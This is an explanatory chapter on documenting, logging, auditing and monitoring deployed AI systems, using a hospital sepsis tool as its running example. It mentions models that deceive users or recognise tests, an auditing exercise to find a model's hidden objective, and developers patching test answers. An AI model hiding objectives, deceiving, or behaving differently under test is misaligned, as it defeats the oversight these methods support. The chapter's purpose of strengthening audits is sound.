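The developer writes the card, and so chooses its wording and which tests and groups it covers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's reliability depends on its author. They doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended using them alongside outside audits, adversarial testing and user feedback.

Most cards also describe a model but not the system around it. Whether a patient gets antibiotics in time depends on the sepsis model, but also on the alert screen, the threshold and the number of nurses on duty. IBM developed an alternative, the FactSheet, in which a supplier documents a whole AI service that may combine several models. A hospital buys a service, so this format suits it better. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) note that FactSheet questions about customers' workflows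 and service monitoring may not apply to a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, considered on its own. The hospital may need a card for the language model that writes its sepsis notes and a FactSheet for the product containing it.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend a new model card for each release, but a developer that doesn't issue one faces no penalty under their proposal. If the developer updates the software without announcing it, a hospital may be left with a card that accurately describes only the previous version.

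### What developers actually write

Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing AI models, displays each model's description under the label "model card". *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022 and found that 32,111, or about 43%, had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

Using software that searched for keywords, Liang and colleagues found a section on training in 74.3% of the cards, but a section on limitations in only 17.4% and one on evaluation in 15.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had cards covering limitations and 47% had cards covering evaluation. Developers who reported results usually gave overall figures, without the breakdown by group that was the main point of the original proposal. A keyword search cannot establish whether a section is accurate or useful, so the cards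 could be worse than these percentages suggest.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards attract users. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. The first batch of 26 models showed no benefit, perhaps because the following weeks included Thanksgiving. Downloads of the second batch of 16 rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. This is weak evidence that cards attract users, and it isn't evidence about safety, since a good card should sometimes persuade people not to download a model.

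*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a newer and much smaller check, found that roughly 60 of 100 Hugging Face cards listed out-of-scope uses. Its sample and definitions differ too much from the earlier ones to show whether cards have improved.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, read 132 documents by hand and asked 22 yes-or-no questions about each. The sample included cards from Hugging Face, companies and the code-sharing site GitHub, plus 30 GitHub descriptions that were not presented as model cards. Fewer than half of the documents covered 18 of the 22 items. Only 32% described situations in which people should not use the model, and 35% discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10% described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem or gave measurements to support what they wrote.

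The Hugging Face cards contained about as much information on average as the GitHub descriptions that never mentioned model cards. Labeling a page a model card evidently does little to change what developers write. Company cards and GitHub cards whose authors had chosen the format were more complete, though this may be because those authors cared more to begin with.

Bhat and colleagues then built DocML, a tool that displays the card's sections beside the developer's code. It reminds the developer of empty sections (nudging) and links each section to the code it describes (traceability). They asked 16 data scientists to improve a model's poor card, half of them with DocML and half without. Three of the eight with the tool added ethical considerations, and none of the other eight did. The researchers had also planted three errors in the card, and DocML did not help people correct them. The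 group with the tool fixed nine in total and the group without it fixed ten. The sessions lasted only about an hour and the groups were small, but it is plausible that a reminder can prompt someone to write a missing paragraph without making them check the existing ones.

Large companies have the staff to do better, but many of them disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed the questions and the list of companies, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it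 did not.

The most troubling finding for accountability after deployment is that companies' use and impact data were among the subjects they disclosed least about. The 2025 index also added seven questions about monitoring after release, including whether a company reports misuse incidents, summarises user feedback, and promises not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith. A high score means that a company has published such information, which is easier than responding well to an incident.

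Test scores often lack the details needed to check them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, gathered 101,843 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). They grouped the results by model, benchmark and scoring method, and 96.5% of these combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers supplied none of the basic settings, and the outsiders supplied 16.6% of them on average.

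For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Several organisations reported scores on the same measure in only 181 cases, and in 94 of those the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some settings may be missing because the researchers' software did not collect them from every document. Even so, a hospital that reads one score in a vendor's card usually has no second result to compare it with, and would struggle to repeat the test.

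### System cards for frontier models

The companies that build the most capable models now publish system cards. These are far longer than the one or two pages Mitchell and colleagues had in mind, and some run to hundreds. They also cover topics the original template barely addressed, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or might deceive its users.

They also describe more than the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one language model that the company released in two forms. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A card that described only the underlying model would miss this difference in what users can do.

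Most of the evidence still comes from before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes its contents as "pre-deployment evaluations". Yet the product can change within days. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and revised it two days later. Several changes were small corrections, but Anthropic also replaced its description of the safeguards on frontier language model development. When the new safeguard is triggered, the system falls back to an Opus model, so a person who chose Fable might receive an answer from a different model. Anthropic published a list of the changes, which was good practice, but somebody investigating an answer from 10 June would still need the first edition of the card and a record of which model had replied.

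OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows what a current card can tell readers about use after release. OpenAI published it on 3 September 2026 and revised the section on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, six days later. In the revision, OpenAI warns that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model reliable in every setting, and tells readers to consider the remaining failures, evidence that the model can recognise a test, and the limits of monitoring. This caution is important and would have been more useful when the card was first published.

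OpenAI reports that Astra responded more safely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests, some of which came from people using the company's products. Those requests are more realistic than ones a tester invents. But a comparison on selected hard cases does not show how often ordinary users receive a harmful answer, or how often Astra might invent a fever in one of the hospital's sepsis notes.

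Updates can also be hard to follow. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists new cards alongside addenda and dated updates, and documents a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in an addendum to the Astra card. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those in two earlier cards. This avoids repetition, but a buyer must read all three documents to learn which safeguards apply.

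### Documents that change with the system

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) argues that issuing a new card with every version would solve only part of the problem. A deployed system can change the world it operates in, and developers may then retrain it on the resulting data. Suppose the sepsis tool raises an alert, a nurse calls a doctor, and early antibiotics prevent the illness from developing. The patient's record may then contain an alert with no sepsis, which looks like a false alarm. If the vendor retrains the model on thousands of such records, it may learn to stop raising alerts for the kind of patients it used to help.

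A model card for the new version would report its test results, which could look excellent if the test records had the same flaw. Gilbert and colleagues object that model cards do not record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected it to do, or what evidence would prove them wrong. They add that a customer may keep using the same software interface while the developer changes the model behind it.

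Their alternative, the Reward Report, is a document that a team updates throughout a system's use. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying to maximise a numerical reward, but they intend the report for any system that developers repeatedly adjust using data. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes the report's six sections. One covers what the designers want the system to optimise, how they will measure success and how the system might fail. Another covers which outside organisations the system will deal with and how it will remain accountable to them.

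Before release, the sepsis tool's vendor might write that it expects fewer late treatments and no rise in missed cases. It would also state what would count as evidence against this prediction, such as a fall in alerts after retraining without a fall in sepsis. The hospital could then check the prediction every few months, and the vendor could not easily redefine success afterwards. The team should keep every dated version, because a document that someone overwrites is worse evidence than an old model card.

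Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample reports for several systems, including Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot and a film recommendation service. These show that the format can fit very different products, but they cannot show whether a team that keeps such a report notices harm sooner. Keeping one also takes considerable work, and the developer still writes it. A company that leaves the limitations section of a model card blank is unlikely to volunteer for a report that needs work every month.

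Dhar and colleagues propose a way for outsiders to get evaluation reports corrected. Each report would link to a form for challenging its claims and name the team that must reply. The developer would publish its review criteria and response deadlines, and would correct the report or run new tests when a challenge proved right. A developer could ignore this process as easily as the rest of a model card, so the hospital should write it into the purchase contract, along with a right to refuse any update that arrives without a new card.

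## Logs, versions and access: what makes a system auditable

A model card records what the vendor claimed about the sepsis tool at release, but when a patient dies, the hospital's board needs to know what the tool did that night. How auditable the tool is depends on what records the hospital and the vendor kept and who may examine them. Much of auditability is traceability, the ability to follow an outcome back to the data, model version, settings and human decisions that produced it.

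The computer scientist Joshua Kroll made the case for traceability in *Outlining Traceability* (2021). Almost everyone agrees that AI systems should be accountable, but engineers and inspectors need more specific requirements to know what to build and test. Kroll examined how AI principles and policy documents from around the world describe traceability, derived software requirements from them, and compared these with existing tools to find the gaps. An inspector can test such a requirement at a hospital by picking a patient at random and checking whether anyone there can say which version of the tool scored him at midnight.

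Kroll's idea of traceability covers why and how people built a system as well as what it did. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a similarly broad log that links technical events to approvals and waivers. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) points out that even a perfect trail does not settle whether a decision was right. It may show that the head of the hospital's data team raised the alert threshold in May, but the board still has to judge whether she should have.

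### What to record about one decision

Suppose a 67-year-old man is recovering from bowel surgery. The tool scores him every hour and never raises an alert. At 03:40 a nurse thinks he looks ill and calls a doctor, who diagnoses sepsis. The table shows an invented log entry for the score at 02:10, including the note that the tool's language model wrote for the nurse.

| Field | Entry | What an investigator can learn |
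|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 May, 02:10 | When the tool produced the score |
| Input | Pulse 112, taken at 02:00; temperature 38.1°C, taken at 22:15; lactate (a blood test) normal, taken at 08:30 the day before | Which data the tool used, and how old they were |
| Model version | 3.2, in use since 3 March | Whether a recent update could explain the score |
| Threshold | 0.7 | Whether the score should have triggered an alert |
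| Output | Score 0.64, no alert; note: "stable after surgery" | What the nurse could see |
| Prompt version | 14 | Which instructions the language model received |
| Settings | Low randomness for the note; lactate results valid for 24 hours | How the software handled old data and wording |
| Retrieved data | Nursing entry from 20:15 | Where the note's content came from |
| Human override | Nurse called doctor at 03:40 (added later) | How staff responded |

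The board can now trace what went wrong. Version 3.2 had been running for ten weeks, so a new update did not cause the failure. The vendor's model card reports tests at a threshold of 0.6. At that threshold, the system would have produced an alert at 02:10, ninety minutes before the nurse acted. The threshold in use was 0.7, and the approval record shows that the head of the data team raised it on 2 May after nurses complained about false alarms. The old lactate result may also have kept the score down. The nurse did well to call the doctor despite a reassuring note, which the language model had based on a six-hour-old entry.

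If the record did not include the threshold, the board would see only a score of 0.64, no alert, and a mention of 0.6 in the model card. It could not tell whether someone at the hospital had raised the threshold or the vendor's software had failed to send the alert. Raising the threshold would be the hospital's own decision, while a software failure would be a defect that could affect every hospital using the tool. The hospital and the vendor would each have a reason to prefer the explanation that blames the other.

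*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina et al., 2025) proposes a standard format for such records, called MedLog. It has nine fields: header, model, user, target (usually the patient), inputs, internal artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. It has no separate field for the threshold, so a hospital should add one. The software opens a record when the model starts running, so a record exists even if there is a crash. It adds the outcome and any feedback later.

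The team tested MedLog in four pilots. In an intensive care unit in Bern, it logged every prediction of an early-warning model at five-minute intervals. The records showed that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already paying close attention, and the hospital stopped sending doctors alarms during that hour. Hospitals should log such changes too, or somebody may later mistake a withheld alarm for a failed one.

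The Bern records also revealed a more dangerous fault. Among patients whose circulation failed within eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since the last lactate test rose from under two hours to over 22. A low score could mean only that nobody had tested the patient recently. An earlier study had found only a minor effect, but it had excluded the moments when lactate measurements were missing, which is when the problem arises. This is good evidence that detailed logs can reveal faults that testing the system misses, though the pilot did not measure whether finding them improved patients' health.

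In a Vietnamese pilot, the software created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%. This was enough for studying alerts, but a hospital that logged only its sepsis alerts would have no log entry for the man on the surgical ward.

The log should also contain the exact text of any note, because running a language model again may produce a different one. In the San Diego pilot, a model repeatedly answered the same questions about patients' records for sepsis quality reports. Its answers all agreed for 83.6% of patient-question pairs. For the rest, an investigator who reran the model could have seen a different answer from the original.

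### How a hash chain exposes later changes

The head of the data team might be tempted to edit the log after the man's diagnosis. A hash chain makes such an edit harder to hide. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data, and in the chain each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous entry's.

As a toy example, suppose the man's scores at 01:10, 02:10 and 03:10 were 58, 64 and 66. To get each fingerprint, multiply the previous one by three, add the new score and keep the last two digits.

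1. The software computes the fingerprints as it writes the log. Starting from zero, the first is 58. The second comes from 3 × 58 + 64 = 238, which gives 38, and the third from 3 × 38 + 66 = 180, which gives 80.
2. The hospital sends the last fingerprint, 80, to somebody it does not control, such as a regulator.
3. An auditor later recalculates the chain. If somebody has changed the 64 to 44, the fingerprints become 58, 18 and 20. The regulator holds 80, so the auditor knows that the log has changed.

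A forger could easily defeat this toy version by also changing the last score to 26, which restores the 80. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find altered data that produces the same value. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, also numbers each row so a check can distinguish a missing row from an altered one.

The second step matters most because anyone with full control of the log could change the 64, recalculate every later fingerprint and leave a chain that looks intact. Outsiders therefore still have to trust an operator that keeps its own log, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes. Instead of a regulator, an independent timestamping service could hold the fingerprint.

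A hash chain does not prove that a log's entries are true or that the log is complete. If a faulty thermometer reports 36.8°C for a feverish patient, the software will protect the wrong number. If the sepsis tool froze for two hours and wrote nothing, the chain would still pass every check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, states that completeness is not among its goals.

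*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of this weakness by Dai, Yang and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that the software running an AI agent kept about itself. A hash chain over that log caught none of them, while a log kept outside the software caught all 28. The remedy is a second, independent record. For instance, the hospital's patient record system could log every request the sepsis tool makes for data, and a two-hour gap in the requests would expose the freeze.

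Zhao and colleagues also argue that an operator must state a claim precisely before anyone can audit it. The claim must name the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed to check it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. "Our tool warns nurses about high-risk patients" is too vague. A more precise claim would be that in May, nurses' phones received an alert within two minutes of every score above the ward's threshold. An auditor could check this by comparing the tool's log with the phone system's.

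One high score with no matching alert in a complete phone log would disprove the claim. Proving it is much harder, because the auditor must also know that the tool's log contains every score. If a necessary record is missing, Zhao and colleagues say the auditor should call the claim undecidable and name the record. An operator could benefit from this rule by losing its logs, so the researchers sensibly recommend reporting the loss as a separate failure. They have not yet tested the method.

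### What an examiner may see

Logs describe past decisions, so an examiner needs access to the system itself to learn how it would treat other patients. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main levels of access. The last column gives a possible use of each for the sepsis tool.

| Access | What the examiner gets | Possible use |
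|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs she chooses | Enter invented patients who differ only in age |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word in a note | Find notes that could easily have come out differently |
| White-box | All the model's internals, and the ability to retrain it | Calculate which small changes in a patient's data suppress an alert |
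| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Count the pregnant patients in the training data |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors cannot try every input, so they tend to find only the failures they think to look for. A developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors also cannot separate the model from the filters around it, so they may credit the model with a safe answer that came from a filter. When they find a failure, they learn little about its cause.

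With white-box access, an examiner can calculate which inputs are likely to cause a failure. She can also train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove come back. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Sample conversations can show only that it did not pander in those cases. If the examiner finds no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal calculations, she has stronger evidence that it will not pander in other cases. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for reading these calculations are still imperfect.

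Auditors' access to documents and data can matter as much as access to a model's internals. Shah and colleagues describe an exercise, also mentioned by Rao and colleagues, in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to them failed.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives evidence about the actual system, works for any kind of model and carries less risk than stronger access. This only partly conflicts with the position of Casper and colleagues, since auditors can be given more than the minimum. The right level of access depends on the system. For the sepsis tool, the training data would probably explain the failures on the maternity ward better than the model's internals. The internals matter more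 for a general-purpose model that might help with a cyberattack, because no examiner can think of every way a criminal might ask for help.

### Security, trade secrets and privacy

Developers' reasons for limiting access vary in strength. When lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Security is a more serious concern, because a thief who copied a powerful model's weights (its internal numbers) could run it without the developer's safeguards. A leak could also reveal trade secrets to a competitor.

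Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can examine a model without taking a copy. The developer can let her write analyses, perhaps using a mock model, then run them on its servers and get back only the results. Casper and colleagues also suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests, since some results could help her reconstruct the weights. Building an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open research problem. Alternatively, the auditor can work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as nuclear inspectors work on site.

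Confidentiality contracts and rules on conflicts of interest, like those for financial auditors, would add legal protection. Casper and colleagues point out that AI companies regularly try to hire one another's researchers, who may take more know-how with them than an auditor would. These points answer concerns about trade secrets well, but they are less convincing for model weights, because a developer cannot undo a leak.

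Protecting privacy requires similar precautions, because the sepsis vendor's training records describe real patients, as would any logs an auditor read. The Bern team removed direct identifiers, encrypted the logs and analysed them in a secure research environment at a university in Zurich. An outside auditor could do the same. All these objections justify controlling access, but not refusing it. Any audit report should state what access the auditor had.

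### Split records, personal data and storage

The record of a decision may be split among several organisations. The hospital has the patient's data and the nurse's response, the vendor has the prompt, and a cloud company may have the only log of which language model replied. Rao and colleagues report that developers, hosts and providers often have only partial information, and that their workshop participants struggled to log events across distributed systems.

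*Decision Provenance* (2018) proposes tracking data as it passes between systems run by different organisations. In practice, the hospital could give each score a reference number, which the vendor and the cloud company would store in their own logs. The number will not help if the vendor deletes its logs after a month or the cloud company refuses to share its own. The purchase contract should therefore cover log retention and access.

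The logs contain health data and show what each nurse did and when. Rao and colleagues note that companies may not be able to share activity logs legally without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Aggregated usage statistics reveal less private information, but people investigating a single death need the individual record.

MedLog reduces the exposure of patient data by letting the log point to the patient's record instead of copying it. The hospital must then preserve the old values, because if somebody corrects a temperature the next morning, the pointer could lead an auditor to a number the tool never used.

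The design in *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive content and erases it after a set period, but keeps the fingerprints and the decisions. The chain still passes its checks after the erasure, so an auditor could confirm that the tool scored the man and raised no alert, but could no longer find out why. The hospital should therefore keep the content at least until the deadlines for complaints and lawsuits have passed.

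Storage costs are a weaker excuse for poor logs than they seem. The Bern pilot produced about 1,000 records per admission, and Noori and colleagues suggest keeping full detail during pilots and after major updates, then relying on samples and summaries. But a 400-bed hospital that scores every patient hourly would create only about 3.5 million records a year. At two kilobytes each, they would take up seven gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Sampling might discard the entry that matters, so the hospital should keep every score. Sampling makes more sense for medical images or long language-model transcripts, which take up far more space.

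Rules and standards may settle some of these choices. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, though Zhao and colleagues note that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. An international standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached the final-draft stage in August 2026.

### Agents that act across many services

An AI agent carries out tasks by operating other software, often with little supervision. Suppose the hospital uses one to respond to sepsis alerts. The agent orders a blood test from an outside laboratory and messages a doctor through a paging company. If the test is then cancelled, the laboratory's log may show only that the cancellation came from the hospital's account, so an investigator could not tell whether a nurse or an agent sent it.

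*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and its deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and finds the case strongest for systems that make payments or contact real people. With these identifiers, the hospital could tell the agent handling one patient from the copies handling others. It could also stop a faulty copy without shutting down the rest, a use that *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes.

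That paper also warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. Even an identifier with no name attached might reveal a user if combined with times and details of the agent's activity. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to say whether such schemes would work at scale. By September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, had an unfinished draft on agent identity.

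A record of which agent acted does not show that anyone approved the action. In a hypothetical case from Zhao and colleagues, a firm claims that a person approves every external email from its agent. The agent sends a document to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The firm's mail system records the delivery, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of anyone approving that document for that recipient. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim. The click is poor evidence of approval because the agent's own software recorded it.

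Zhao and colleagues found a related gap in the draft standard. Its minimum audit record includes the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. A log could meet that minimum without showing where the document went. For the blood test, the laboratory should record the patient, the test, the agent's identifier and the permission it relied on, and the hospital should keep its own record of who gave that permission.

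## Measuring whether a deployed prediction system still works

A log shows what the sepsis tool did on one night. To find out whether the tool still works, the hospital has to compare thousands of its scores with what happened to the patients, then decide whether a bad month reflects a real decline or chance. The model card provides the baseline figures for judging the results. A small data team can do the arithmetic, but establishing which patients really had sepsis is harder.

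### Data drift and concept drift

Let x be all the data the tool receives about a patient, such as age, pulse and temperature, and let y be the outcome, 1 if the patient develops sepsis and 0 if not. P(x) describes how common each kind of patient is. P(y given x) is the chance that a patient of a particular kind develops sepsis. Data drift is a change in P(x), and concept drift is a change in P(y given x).

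Suppose the tool raises an alert for every patient with a fever and a fast pulse.

| | Patients with fever and fast pulse | Share of them who develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| When the vendor tested the tool | 10% | 20% |
| After data drift | 30% | 20% |
| After concept drift | 10% | 5% |

After data drift, nurses get three times as many alerts, each as likely to be right as before. Concept drift doesn't change the number of alerts, but each is only a quarter as likely to be right. A new guideline on giving antibiotics early could cause concept drift, because fewer feverish patients would go on to develop sepsis. Data drift can also reduce accuracy if the tool handles the new patients badly, as on the maternity ward.

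A hospital can test for a change in P(x) as soon as it has recorded the inputs. To test for a change in P(y given x), called concept drift, it must also know the outcomes, which arrive later. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes separate tests. Standard tests cannot compare P(y given x) directly, so the paper's test for concept drift compares inputs and outcomes together and assumes that P(x) has stayed the same. If both have changed, the test can detect a difference but cannot tell how much of it comes from each. The paper also describes label shift, in which a disease becomes more common but the people who have it look the same as before, as with flu in winter. A hospital can often handle label shift by moving the alert threshold, without retraining the model.

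The Covid-19 pandemic showed how hard it is to tell these changes apart. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis model made by Epic Systems, a large US supplier of health records software, because of spurious alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) said the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reported that the share of patients triggering an alert from the same model each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first Covid cases to 21% three weeks after.

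The hospitals had also cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. This is data drift, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. But the cancellations alone cannot explain the whole rise. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have come from 14% of those who remained, not 21%. The other alerts must have come from new or sicker patients. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we cannot tell from their counts how many of these alerts were false.

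*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses across the country. The paper warns that drift may be greater at hospitals with more varied patients or faster-changing practices.

### The population stability index

Banks have measured data drift for years, because a lender may wait twelve months to learn whether a borrower will default. Their usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides people into groups, or bins, and compares each bin's share of the population now with its share when the developer built the model:

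PSI = the sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the sepsis vendor's test patients fell into four equal age groups, and the hospital's patients have become younger since it took over a neighbouring maternity unit.

| Age | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new ÷ old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 25% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
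| 40 to 59 | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| 60 to 74 | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| 75 and over | 25% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.23 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another.

By custom, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. The hospital's 0.23 therefore counts as small, even though the share of patients aged 75 and over has fallen by more than half. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) traces these cut-offs to a rule of thumb and finds it hard to justify statistically. It proposes a measure based on effect sizes and recommends treating values above 0.1 as practically significant. The same four age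 groups also score 0.23 on that measure, which makes the change practically significant rather than small.

The usual cut-offs are also the same regardless of the number of patients or bins. If an analyst sorts 100 patients into ten bins, the index will exceed 0.1 more than one time in three even when nothing has changed. If a bin was empty when the vendor tested the tool but now contains even one patient, the index is infinite.

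The PSI can also flag a real but harmless change. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that runs a credit check on everyone for marketing. Every customer's file then shows an extra enquiry, which a credit model may count as a sign of risk, even though the customers are no riskier than before.

The index can also miss a dangerous change. In the concept drift example, the share of feverish patients stays at 10%, so the index is zero even though most of the correct alerts turn into false ones. The index also barely changes when a fault affects few patients. Suppose one ward has 3% of the hospital's patients, and its thermometers start sending temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. The tool would read a normal 98.6 as an impossible fever. With four equal temperature bins, all the ward's patients would land in the top one, and the index would be about 0.003. A check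 for impossible values would find this fault within minutes.

Hospitals should apply the index to the tool's inputs as well as its final score, because changes in the inputs can offset each other. For example, patients may become older, which raises their scores, while fewer have fevers, which lowers them. For a board that prefers a measure without logarithms, du Pisanie and colleagues suggest reporting the overlap between the old and new populations. This is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each row, which here is 25 + 25 + 20 + 10 = 80%.

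### Catching a slow decline

Suppose the hospital treats 20 patients with sepsis a month, and the tool normally misses 20% of them, an average of four. If the miss rate rises to 30%, the average becomes six. Nobody would notice the change from a single month's count, because an unchanged tool will miss seven or more patients about one month a year by chance.

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up small excesses over time. The analyst picks a reference value halfway between the good and bad averages, in this case five. Each month she adds the number of missed cases to a running total and subtracts five. If the total falls below zero, she resets it to zero so a long good spell cannot hide a later decline. When the total reaches a limit, the chart raises an alarm.

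| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases out of 20 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

With a limit of five, the alarm goes off in month seven, although no single month looked terrible. A limit of three would have set it off in month five.

A lower limit detects a decline sooner but causes more false alarms. If cases are independent, a limit of five takes about five months to detect a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30%, and produces a false alarm about once every six years on average. A limit of three takes about three months and produces a false alarm about every 20 months. Three seems better for the sepsis tool. The extra false alarms, about one every two years, would each take up a few days of an analyst's time, while each month of undetected decline means two more missed patients.

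The hospital should keep a second chart for false alarms, because a tool can catch as many cases as before while its false alarms exhaust the nurses. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) describes a model used across the Veterans Health Administration that produced more false alarms over time. It warns that hospitals may overlook extra work for staff if they track only how well a model ranks patients by risk.

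CUSUM is a type of control chart, and engineers originally designed many control charts for factories. According to *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, manufacturers have much more uniform data and much more control over how they collect it. A hospital might have 12 sepsis cases one month and 31 the next, so the analyst should subtract a quarter of that month's cases instead of a fixed five.

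### How many cases a test needs

A hospital may also want a formal test of whether performance has fallen. Suppose the tool's sensitivity, the share of true sepsis cases it catches, was 80% at release, and the hospital wants to detect a fall to 70%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The normal distribution gives 1.645 for the 5% and 0.842 for the 80%, and the number of true cases needed is:

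n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 109

At 20 cases a month, the hospital would have 109 cases in less than six months. A decline in performance for one group takes far longer to detect. If 5% of admitted patients develop sepsis, the hospital needs 2,180 admissions to see 109 cases. To see 109 cases in a group that makes up 10% of patients and gets sepsis at the same rate, it needs 21,800 total admissions.

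| Fall in sensitivity from 80% to | True cases needed | Admissions, all patients | Admissions, for a group that is 10% of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 419 | 8,380 | 83,800 |
| 70% | 109 | 2,180 | 21,800 |
| 60% | 29 | 580 | 5,800 |

At 400 admissions a month, reaching 21,800 would take about four and a half years. The vendor would probably have replaced the model several times by then, and each new version would restart the count.

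These figures are enough only if the original 80% is exact. If it came from a test on a limited number of patients, the hospital would need about 231 cases from before the change and 231 from after it. Even if the 80% is exact, doubling the accepted chance of a false alarm to 10% only reduces the requirement from 109 cases to 81.

Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If the hospital tests 20 separate groups at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical methods that control the overall rate of false alarms when many tests run at once, but stricter tests need even more cases to detect a real change.

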